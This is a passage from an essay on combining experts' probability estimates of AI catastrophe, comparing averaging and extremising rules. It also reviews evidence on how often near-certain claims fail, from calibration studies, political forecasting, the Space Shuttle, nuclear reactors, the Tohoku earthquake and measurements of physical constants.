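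Neyman gives a sharper example, in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it a 0.04% chance, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. The logarithmic pool does better here because each low figure comes from an expert who has looked under that bed. With AI catastrophe, it is much less clear that the people who give very low figures have seen something the others have not.

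Sevilla also tested the rules on 899 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. The differences are small, and Metaculus forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%, so the test contained no near-certain claims. The arithmetic mean did better in a test with AI forecasters. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined the forecasts of pairs of language models, using weights learned from data. A weighted arithmetic mean beat both members of the pair in 63% of 1,121 pairs, and a weighted mean of log-odds did so in 51%.

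The geometric mean also has a theoretical advantage called external Bayesianity. If everyone learns the same new fact and agrees on how strong it is as evidence, pooling before updating gives the same result as updating before pooling. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. If one expert is at 1% and another at 50%, and they see evidence that is ten times more probable if the event will happen than if it won't, the arithmetic mean gives 77% when they pool first but 50% when they update first.

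Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that the second calculation should also have updated the experts' weights. The expert who had thought the evidence less likely should now have less weight, and with that correction both orders give 77%. On this view, the geometric mean discards information, because it keeps the weights equal after one expert has turned out to be the better forecaster.

The arithmetic mean is easiest to justify when a listener has no idea which expert to believe. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a blog post, gives the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the chance of the event is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

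Ord's reply to Sevilla gives an example of how the averaging rule can change a decision. Someone can choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a chance of a prize worth 500. One expert puts the chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the arithmetic mean, which makes it the better choice, but only about 5 under the geometric mean. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but under the geometric mean the gamble would be a bad choice even if the prize were 500,000. That can't be right if there is a fair chance that the first expert's 10% is correct.

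In Ord's other example, which is closer to a catastrophe, two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One says it has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and the other says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds puts the risk at about one in three million, but nobody should sleep there. Another forecaster objected that two well-calibrated surveyors would never disagree so widely, so one of them must have made a terrible mistake. Ord agreed that a tiny number from a calibrated person would deserve great weight, but said scientists often report the result of a calculation without allowing for the chance that the calculation is flawed.

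Sevilla and Ord disagree less than it first seems, because Sevilla accepts the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another, and most of Ord's examples are of that kind. The geometric mean of odds works best for careful people who have weighed roughly the same evidence, including each other's views and the chance that they are wrong. The arithmetic mean is right when the experts hold rival theories and exactly one is correct, but nobody knows which.

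Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control a superintelligence suits an arithmetic mean, because either the claim or its denial must be true. The panel's 99% could stand for a claim of this kind, and the other nine answers for the chance of catastrophe if the claim is false. The geometric mean of odds for those nine is 2.2%. The combined estimate is 11.9% if the claim has a 10% chance of being true, and 3.2% if it has a 1% chance. The hard part is choosing that probability, and equal weighting sets it at 10% only because the panel has ten people. Some elicitation methods instead weight experts by their results on test questions.

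The choice of averaging rule also depends on how one measures error. Neyman and Roughgarden study which forecast guarantees the largest improvement over repeating the number of an expert picked at random. If two experts answer 10% and 50%, that forecast is 30%, the arithmetic mean, under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it is 25%, the geometric mean of odds. The logarithmic penalty for calling something impossible is infinite if it then happens. The geometric mean thus suits experts who expect a heavy penalty for a wrong zero, but no one would be left to penalize an expert who wrongly ruled out extinction.

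No single pooled number serves every purpose. Ord considers an institution that one expert gives a 10% chance of failing each year and another gives a 0.1% chance. It should last ten years on average if the first expert is right and 1,000 if the second is, so the average expected life is 505 years. A constant yearly risk of 0.2% would give the same expected life, but the arithmetic mean of the two risks is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1%. Working out the consequences of each expert's figure and averaging those is safer than pooling the risks first.

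### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.73, the square root of 3, lowers the panel's geometric mean from 5.0% to 0.6%.

An average of expert forecasts can be pushed outward, away from the belief everyone started from, because each expert's answer contains some of that belief and averaging keeps it at full strength however much separate evidence the group has. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that any weighted average of differing forecasts falls short of the best use of the forecasters' information and needs this push. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) is more cautious about probabilities. It concludes that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt but isn't guaranteed to, and that teams of superforecasters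 (people with a proven record on short-range questions) need little or none because they have already shared what they know.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, add two conditions on extremising. The more evidence the experts share, the less their pooled forecast should be extremised, and with enough shared evidence it should sometimes move inward instead. They also measure extremeness from the base rate, the probability before anyone has special information, rather than from 50%. So in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one.

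The base rate determines whether this adjustment raises or lowers the AI panel's estimate. Pushing the panel's 5.0% away from 50% lowers it. But if the experts had started from 1%, their 5.0% would already be a move upward, and a push of the same strength would raise it to 14.9%. There is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe.

Extremising has had mixed results in practice. It improved scores in forecasting tournaments, where people often knew different things and were underconfident as a group. On Sevilla's Metaculus questions, pushing forecasts away from 50% cut the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111. Pushing them away from 36%, the share of those questions that had ended in "yes", cut it to 0.106, though he knew that share only in hindsight. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), which tested AI forecasts, extremising with a power of 1.73 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517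 to 0.1542. People who extremise normally choose the power using past questions of the same kind, and there are none for the end of humanity.

Extremising corrects a group estimate that is too timid, so it pulls against the discount for argument failure, which corrects individual overconfidence by making near-certain claims less extreme. Tammet and colleagues consider a pair of experts with separate evidence who both started at 50%. If both state their log-odds correctly, the pooled log-odds need doubling. If both exaggerate twofold, no change is needed, and if they exaggerate fourfold, the pooled log-odds need halving. Extremising also increases the influence of outliers. When the panel's 99% becomes 99.9999%, the pooled odds rise 2.5-fold without extremising and 4.9-fold with a power of 1.73. The case for extremising AI experts' pooled estimate is weak because they mostly read the same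 papers and argue with one another in public, and several have made near-certain claims.

### Floors, ceilings and dropped answers

Analysts who want to use the geometric mean of odds have to do something about zeros. The usual repair is clipping, which replaces any answer below a chosen floor with the floor, and any answer above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling. Tammet and colleagues clip their pooled forecasts at one in a million and its mirror image, because a forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out wrong would ruin a bettor. Such a floor looks like a technical detail. Here is what it does to the panel if the least worried expert says 0 and the analyst clips each answer before pooling:

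| Floor | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% |
| One in a million | 3.2% |
| One in a billion | 1.6% |

The result varies sixfold with the choice of floor, and the nine experts who did not say 0 have no influence on that choice. If the panel contains both a 0 and a 100%, a matching floor and ceiling cancel out, and the pooled figure is 7.7% for any floor of 0.1% or less. This stability depends on the analyst's assumption that the two extreme experts are equally sure and equally credible.

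Dropping the top and bottom answers removes the need to choose a floor, but you then have to choose how many to drop. On the original panel, the trimmed mean is 11.6% with one answer gone from each end, 7.2% with two, 5.5% with three and 5%, the median, with four. Each trim removes one optimist for every pessimist, but the 99% answer contributes 9.9 points to the panel's arithmetic mean and the 0.01% answer almost nothing, so the first trim cuts the estimate by more than a third. The same trim lowers the geometric mean of odds less, from 5.0% to 4.3%. With either mean, trimming discards extreme answers from well-informed insiders as well as from cranks.

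A better-grounded repair is to correct each answer for argument failure before pooling. With the values from the earlier table (a 1% chance that the argument fails and a fallback probability of 10%), the panel's geometric mean of odds is 6.3%. Changing the 99% answer to 99.9999% raises it only to 6.8%, while the uncorrected figure rises from 5.0% to 11.6%. A 0 and a 100% in the same panel also give 6.8%, so a single 0 or 100% no longer fixes the result. The correction should not be added to an arithmetic mean whose weights already express each expert's chance of being right, because that would count the same doubt twice.

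The two values still set a floor and a ceiling, which would move if the values changed. With a fallback of 1%, for example, an answer of 0 would become 0.01% instead of 0.1%. But the values are claims about the world, unlike a floor picked for the software's convenience, so an expert who objects can try to show that arguments like theirs fail less than one time in a hundred.

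## How often people who claim near-certainty are wrong

The 1% chance of argument failure in the earlier tables was an assumption. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how often people are wrong when they say they are sure, and the rate is usually much higher than 1%. In two of the largest studies, about a quarter of the claims that people called certain were false. The reasoning behind those claims must have been unsound at least that often, since bad reasoning can also reach a true conclusion. But most of the claims were quick answers to quiz questions or short-term political forecasts, which differ from a scientist's considered view of a catastrophe.

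### Quiz answers at a million to one

In classic experiments from 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked volunteers general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them estimate the chance that each answer was right. When volunteers said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70–85% of the time.

People may say 100% because they are rounding up, so the researchers also asked for odds. Answers that volunteers put at 100 to 1 should have been right 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, 85–90% were right. Answers given longer odds were therefore slightly more accurate, but a 10,000-fold increase in the stated odds, from 100 to 1 to a million to 1, raised the true odds only from 2.7 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

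The researchers then offered a game to test whether the volunteers meant their odds. For each answer that a volunteer had put at 50 to 1 or better, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones. The volunteer would win a dollar if the chip was red and lose a dollar if the answer was wrong. A volunteer who was right on 50 of every 51 such answers would break even on average. Most volunteers were willing to play. With 27% of these answers wrong, they would lose 27 dollars for every 100 answers and win about two.

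People are most overconfident about hard questions and tend to be underconfident about easy ones, so a researcher who picks tricky questions will find more overconfidence. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that general-knowledge questions seem to produce relatively high overconfidence, and that how researchers ask people to state their confidence also affects the results.

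### Political experts on the impossible and the certain

Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting is closer to the AI debate because its participants were experts making predictions about public affairs. Over almost 20 years, it collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each was.

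About 15% of the outcomes that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway, and more than a quarter of their sure things did not, according to David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, puts the share of sure things that failed to happen at about 27%. Experience and access to classified information made no difference to the experts' accuracy. Many of them would not accept that they were wrong and described bad misses as near misses.

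The same review is too harsh when it repeats the popular summary that the experts did little better than a "dart-throwing chimp". If a chimp chose at random among three outcomes, 33% of its "impossible" outcomes would happen and 67% of its "sure things" wouldn't. The experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates, but their extreme answers did contain information. Tetlock himself rejects the chimp comparison in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complaining that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

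### Officials and tournament forecasters

The largest recent study covers people who advise governments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Participants each judged 30 to 40 statements, giving the chance that each one was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

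The officials gave 6,835 answers of 0% or 100%, and more than 25% of those were wrong. Statements that they rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. They could tell likely statements from unlikely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out that advantage. The officials who expressed the most certainty also tended to be the least accurate.

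Most of these questions were about present facts. A smaller set of 2,546 forecasts showed even more overconfidence, though Friedman warns that the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard.

Tournament forecasters do better. The Good Judgment Project, a multi-year tournament that Tetlock helped lead, recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. According to Friedman, events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, so they were wrong three times as often as they expected. Forecasting platforms rarely provide data on probabilities much more extreme than this. For example, the Metaculus forecasts that Sevilla used to compare averaging rules ranged only from 1% to 99%.

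| Group | Claim | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz volunteers, 1977 | 100 to 1 | 27% |
| Quiz volunteers, 1977 | 10,000 to 1 up to a million to 1 | 10–15% |
| Tetlock's political experts | Impossible or nearly impossible | 15% |
| Tetlock's political experts | Sure thing | 27% |
| National security officials | 0% or 100% | More than 25% |
| National security officials | 95% | 38% |
| Good Judgment Project forecasters | 95% | About 15% |

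In Tetlock's study, claims that something was certain were wrong nearly twice as often as claims that something was impossible. Friedman found a similar gap when some officials used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time.

A researcher could accidentally produce such a gap by writing too many false statements. Friedman therefore gave half of a group one version of a question and the other half its opposite. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Their answers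 may therefore imply a higher probability of AI catastrophe when they are asked for the chance that one occurs than when they are asked for the chance that none does.

Overconfidence is less consistent in written intelligence reports. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which were underconfident. In a second study, 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were strongly overconfident at first but improved over time, and a third study, of 99 forecasts, had mixed results. Friedman suggests that analysts' organisations may restrain their intuitions, sometimes too much. If so, the 25% error rate for snap answers is too high for a scientific report reviewed by several people, though it may be a fairer guide to an answer given on a podcast.

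### Feedback, training and expertise

Some groups show little or no overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service, all of whom get regular feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain too often finds out within weeks, because too many of those days stay dry. Tetlock's experts mostly had no such feedback.

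Brief training can also help. Friedman had a random group of 689 officials spend about two minutes on a graph of earlier participants' overconfidence and advice that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the graph. Their answers were on average 23 points away from 50%, against 28 for the other group, and this caution explained about nine-tenths of the improvement. They still did worse than someone who always said 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts. The Good Judgment Project got better forecasts with a one-hour online course.

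Training of this kind makes people less certain in general, but it does not help them identify which of their certainties are wrong. Knowledge of the subject might, and Tetlock and colleagues tested this over unusually long periods. In 1988 and 1997, small groups of specialists and other well-educated forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also predicted changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

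The nuclear specialists did better than non-specialists. When they put an event's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists. When they put it below 50%, the event happened 2% of the time, against 4%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Events they put below 50% happened 9% of the time, against 10% for non-specialists. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects that gave experts a good chance of success.

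The study provides limited evidence about claims of impossibility because its probability scale moved in steps of ten percentage points. Forecasters had to round anything below 5% down to zero, so a zero could mean 4% or one in a billion. Zeros made up 65% of all their answers.

### How much weight a certain adviser gets

Overconfident experts do more harm if listeners find certainty persuasive. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, tested this in two experiments with imaginary losses. In the first, 61 engineering students in Paris considered a possible loss of €1,000 after hearing from two experts. In one version, both experts put the risk at 10%. In another, both put it between 0% and 20%. In the third, one expert said 0% and the other said 20%.

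A computer then offered each student a series of choices between the risk and a certain loss, adjusting the certain loss until the student found the two about equally bad. On average, the students would accept a certain loss of €146 when both experts said 10%, €221 when both gave the range, and €102 when one said 0% and the other said 20%. After allowing for the students' general attitudes to risk, Baillon and colleagues calculated that the students treated the disagreement like a known risk of about 6%. This is below the 10% average of the two estimates and implies that the students gave about 70% of the weight to the expert who said 0%.

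The second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, did not repeat that result. The 61 students whose answers the researchers kept treated the same disagreement like a known risk of 10%. This time the researchers also asked the students directly for their best estimate of the probability. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average estimate was 91%, one point above the midpoint, which gives the certain expert 55% of the weight. When one expert said 0% and the other 20%, the average estimate was the midpoint, 10%.

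Baillon and colleagues conclude that people give extra weight to advisers who express certainty. The effect was statistically significant in places but large only in the first experiment. In the second, the typical student took the midpoint. Giving a certain adviser more weight can be sensible, since that person may know something the other doesn't. But it also gives advisers a reason to exaggerate their certainty, so Baillon and colleagues recommend paying them in a way that makes honesty their best strategy.

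The experiments are a weak guide to how a legislator would weigh LeCun against Yampolskiy. The experts were invented, had no names, records or arguments, and never differed by more than 20 points. The participants were students paid a flat fee whatever they chose, whereas underwriters respond to conflicting advice when setting real prices.

### From ordinary questions to a single catastrophe

How often events that experts call impossible happen depends on how common those events were to begin with, so Tetlock's 15% doesn't apply to every such event. Each of Tetlock's questions had three possible outcomes, so the odds of any one of them started at about 1 to 2. Of the outcomes experts called certain, 73% happened, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. Hearing "certain" from one of these experts should have multiplied a listener's odds by about five, and hearing "impossible" should have divided them by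 about three.

Those multipliers are more useful than the raw failure rates. If an event's starting probability is 1%, it would rise to about 5% if an expert as informative as Tetlock's called the event certain, and fall to about 0.4% if the expert called it impossible. Nobody has checked whether experts are that informative about AI catastrophe, and there is no agreed starting probability.

Very small probabilities are also hard to test. If an expert often claims a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, a tester would need about 300,000 comparable, independent claims with no errors to be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher. At one claim a day, that would take more than 800 years. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free claims needed is three divided by the claimed error rate.

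Large datasets contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. The Good Judgment Project collected nearly a million forecasts, but they covered only about 500 events, and people forecasting the same event tend to be right or wrong together. Even if all 500 events had received near-certain forecasts and every forecast had been right, the data would only have shown that the error rate was below about 0.6%.

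Overconfidence is much easier to detect than justified confidence is to confirm. If 100 independent claims each really have a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of even one error among them is about 0.1%. A single mistake would therefore be strong evidence that the claims were made too confidently. For the same reason, a few hundred quiz questions can discredit odds of a million to one, although a quiz of that size can't confirm them.

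Error rates at 99% are also weak evidence about claims at 99.9999%. The quiz volunteers made only slightly fewer errors when they gave longer odds, which suggests that people add extra nines because they feel sure, not because they have calculated the odds. But some people have done a calculation. A lottery ticket's chance of winning may be one in 100 million, and nobody should raise that to 15% because political experts are often wrong. The quiz results apply best to claims with no calculation behind them, including Yampolskiy's extra nines.

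A forecaster with a good record on ordinary questions can still miss a catastrophe. In 1997 the nuclear proliferation specialists in Tetlock's study put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25 years. The other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Had one happened in the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this must happen whenever experts dismiss a danger more firmly than everyone else does. They recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it more heavily penalizes dismissing something that then happens. Under either rule, each year without an AI catastrophe will improve the relative score of people who gave it a very low chance for that year, even if the true risk was several percent.

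## Official estimates of rare disasters compared with what happened

People answered most of the questions in those studies in seconds or minutes. Specialists with data and time make official safety estimates, so the record of those estimates is a better guide to how much to trust a very low probability of catastrophe.

### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, compares NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

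The shuttles flew until 2011, with 133 successful missions and two losses, or one loss in about 68 flights. That record is about 260,000 times more probable if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight than if it was 1 in 100,000.

*Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk* (Jones, 2019) traces how the low figures came about. A NASA contractor found that solid-fuel boosters like the shuttle's had failed in about 1 launch in 40. The study's sponsor at NASA disregarded this record and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. A second study, for the Air Force, found "no quantitative justification at all" for these figures and suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center still put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 in 1985. The next year a booster seal failed and destroyed Challenger.

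Feynman used a count by the range safety officer, who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the count covered unmanned rockets, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

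The managers based their overall figure on judgement instead of data, so there was no calculation to check. They did have a model of the seals, but it was a bad one. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings on earlier flights, which the designers had never intended. Because the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam and calling the bridge safe. The formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve and others half as high.

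Careful analysis also underestimated the risk, though by much less. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. It then removes what engineers had learned from the two accidents, to estimate what a detailed analysis could have found at the time. It estimates that the real risk just before Challenger was about five times that figure.

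Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. In 1998 an official assessment put the risk at 1 in 234. Around then NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank to comply with a rule on Freon, and more debris began to hit the shuttle. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this raised the total risk by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of foam broke Columbia's heat shield, and the shuttle came apart on re-entry.

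Estimates made in hindsight can be wrong too, by being too high. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely would have been only about 12%. Either the early crews were lucky or a model built after two accidents somewhat overestimates the risk of the early flights.

The flight record also isn't enough to settle the 1986 dispute over the shuttle's main engines. Feynman collected failure estimates of 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from NASA's engineers, 1 in 100,000 from NASA's managers and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. The engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, but a record with no such losses would still have had about a one in four chance if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight.

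### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full analysis of how a commercial reactor's core might melt. The study listed the chains of equipment failures that could lead to a melt, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined these to get a rate of one melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

Benjamin and colleagues compare this with about 15,000 reactor-years of experience worldwide, which included accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The result depends on what one counts:

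| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, early years only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Only the accident of a kind the study covered | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Each melted reactor separately (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 |

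The low count leaves out Three Mile Island because the study had not considered how poor control-room instruments could mislead operators. It leaves out Chernobyl because operators caused that accident through wrong actions that analysts at the time did not model. Excluding these accidents is a fair way to check the arithmetic for the accidents on the analysts' list. But people who live near a reactor need the probability of a meltdown from any cause, and if an estimate's defenders can exclude whatever it missed, the accident record can never show that the estimate was wrong.

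A better objection from the study's defenders is that it was about American reactors, and no American power company ran one like Chernobyl's. The tenfold figure is also probably too harsh on the study, because it covers a short period that happened to contain two accidents.

All these multiples also rest on very few events. At the study's rate, 15,000 reactor-years should produce 0.75 melts on average, with about a 4% chance of three or more. Three melts are statistically compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year.

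Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as a known risk because analysts knew that an earthquake or flood could cut a plant's power. They add that nobody can rule out that it was just an extremely rare event. The estimates of earthquakes and tsunamis on that coast suggest that it was more than bad luck.

### The Tohoku earthquake

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 off north-eastern Japan had a magnitude of 9.0, and its tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. The Japanese government had officially forecast a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, the worst-hit prefecture, within 30 years. The largest earthquake it listed anywhere along that coast was about 8.2. An increase of one magnitude means roughly 32 times as much energy, so the 2011 earthquake released about 16 times as much as the largest one listed and nearly 180 times as much as the one forecasters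 thought almost certain.

The limit on expected earthquake size rested on history and theory. Forecasters divided the plate boundary into segments and gave each a typical earthquake size, based mainly on a few centuries of records. They assumed that the segments would mostly break separately. The seismologists Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori also proposed in 1980 that the greatest earthquakes happen where a young plate sinks quickly beneath another. The plate off Tohoku is old, at about 130 million years, so under their rule its largest earthquakes should have magnitudes in the low 8s.

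There was evidence against both assumptions. In 2004 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the plate-age rule had predicted a much smaller one, and in 2007 Seth Stein and Emile Okal showed that the pattern behind the rule largely disappeared with better data. Geologists had found sand from a tsunami in the year 869 several kilometres inland near Sendai, and in 2001 they warned that such waves might return every 800 to 1,100 years. In 2008 engineers at the Fukushima plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated from an earlier government warning that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for less than 6 metres, and TEPCO had not raised them by 2011.

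The Tohoku forecast therefore failed because of a wrong theory (the plate-age rule), a wrong model (segments that break separately) and an omitted event, rather than errors in the calculations.

Later in 2011, Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu asked whether the map had failed because of *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck*. They noted that the deadly earthquakes in China in 2008 and Haiti in 2010 had also struck areas mapped as relatively safe, and they called for objective tests of hazard maps. Geller pointed out that since 1979 the earthquakes that killed ten or more people in Japan had struck places where the national map showed relatively low risk. In 2012 Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda defended the mapping method, arguing that a low probability does not mean a place is safe and that the mistake at Tohoku was in the magnitudes that seismologists put into the method.

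Hanks and colleagues are right that one earthquake can't refute a probability. Low-risk zones also cover much of Japan, so we should expect some deadly earthquakes there. But Tohoku was a stronger test, because the forecast had in effect ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake.

### Physical constants

Disasters are too rare to show how often specialists are wrong, but scientific measurements are common and are published with error ranges. If those ranges are right, a much better later measurement should fall more than two standard errors from the old value about 5% of the time.

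Shlyakhter's *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994) compared the earliest and latest values of quantities in particle and nuclear physics. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, and about 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times as many as expected. These figures exclude misses of more than ten standard errors. The electron's accepted mass in 1961 was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value. A 1986 study by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that 7% of 306 particle estimates fell outside ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share was between 7% and 57%, according to the blog Overcoming Bias.

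In the largest study, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined standard error.

| Gap between two measurements | Expected | Physical constants | Particle physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard errors | 4.6% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 14% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
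| More than 5 | 0.00006% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Physicists' measurements of constants disagreed by two or more standard errors about five times as often as expected under a normal distribution (the bell curve), and by five or more about 137,000 times as often. Large errors are almost impossible under that distribution, but in practice they come from mistakes and influences that nobody thought of. For example, physicists measuring a particle's mass at CERN did not know for five years that electric trains nearby were disturbing their accelerator's magnets.

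Experience helped in some fields but not in others. Bailey found that six leading national laboratories had far fewer large disagreements than other laboratories on physical standards, such as mass and length, but did no better at chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

Scientists still seem to underestimate their errors, although komponisto argued about Kelvin that scientists know what went wrong in the past and have fixed it. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) examines this argument for the speed at which the universe is expanding, and points out that the leading specialists of the 1970s were also convinced that their measurements were sound. *Hubble tensions* (2022) compares 163 published values with their weighted average. If the stated errors were accurate, fewer than one value would be expected to lie more than 2.8 standard errors from the average,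 but many do, including many published after 2000. This comparison assumes that the average is the true value. But Bailey's data support the same conclusion, since measurements made after 2000 had large errors about as often as older ones in most fields.

Agreement between experts can also mislead. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes measurements of a ratio that physicists knew should equal one. Given their error ranges, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so closely around one. The physicists had probably stopped looking for mistakes when they got the expected answer.

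### Disasters that did not come

Official estimates have also been too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, NASA's risk analysts put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at "less than 5 percent". The programme's designers estimated early on that 30 astronauts would die for every three who came back. Three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad, but none died in space, and six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so and came home. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million.

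Jones thinks the frightening risk estimates, together with the Apollo 1 fire, drove engineers to the extraordinary care that made the programme succeed. If so, the forecast helped to prevent the failures it predicted. It may also have been too pessimistic, and we can't tell from one programme how much each explanation contributed. NASA's administrator feared that publishing the numbers would do "irreparable harm", and the agency gave up numerical risk assessment. Jones blames that decision, and the confidence that came with Apollo's success, for the neglect of risk in the shuttle's design.

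Other predictions were more emphatic. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" whatever anyone did. Famines did kill millions in that decade, but harvests grew faster than the population and nothing on the predicted scale occurred. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that, without an agreement to restrict nuclear arms, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. None has gone off in war since 1945. Snow could have cited the partial test ban that the nuclear powers signed in 1963, but the arms race continued, so the treaty is a weak explanation for why something he called certain didn't happen.

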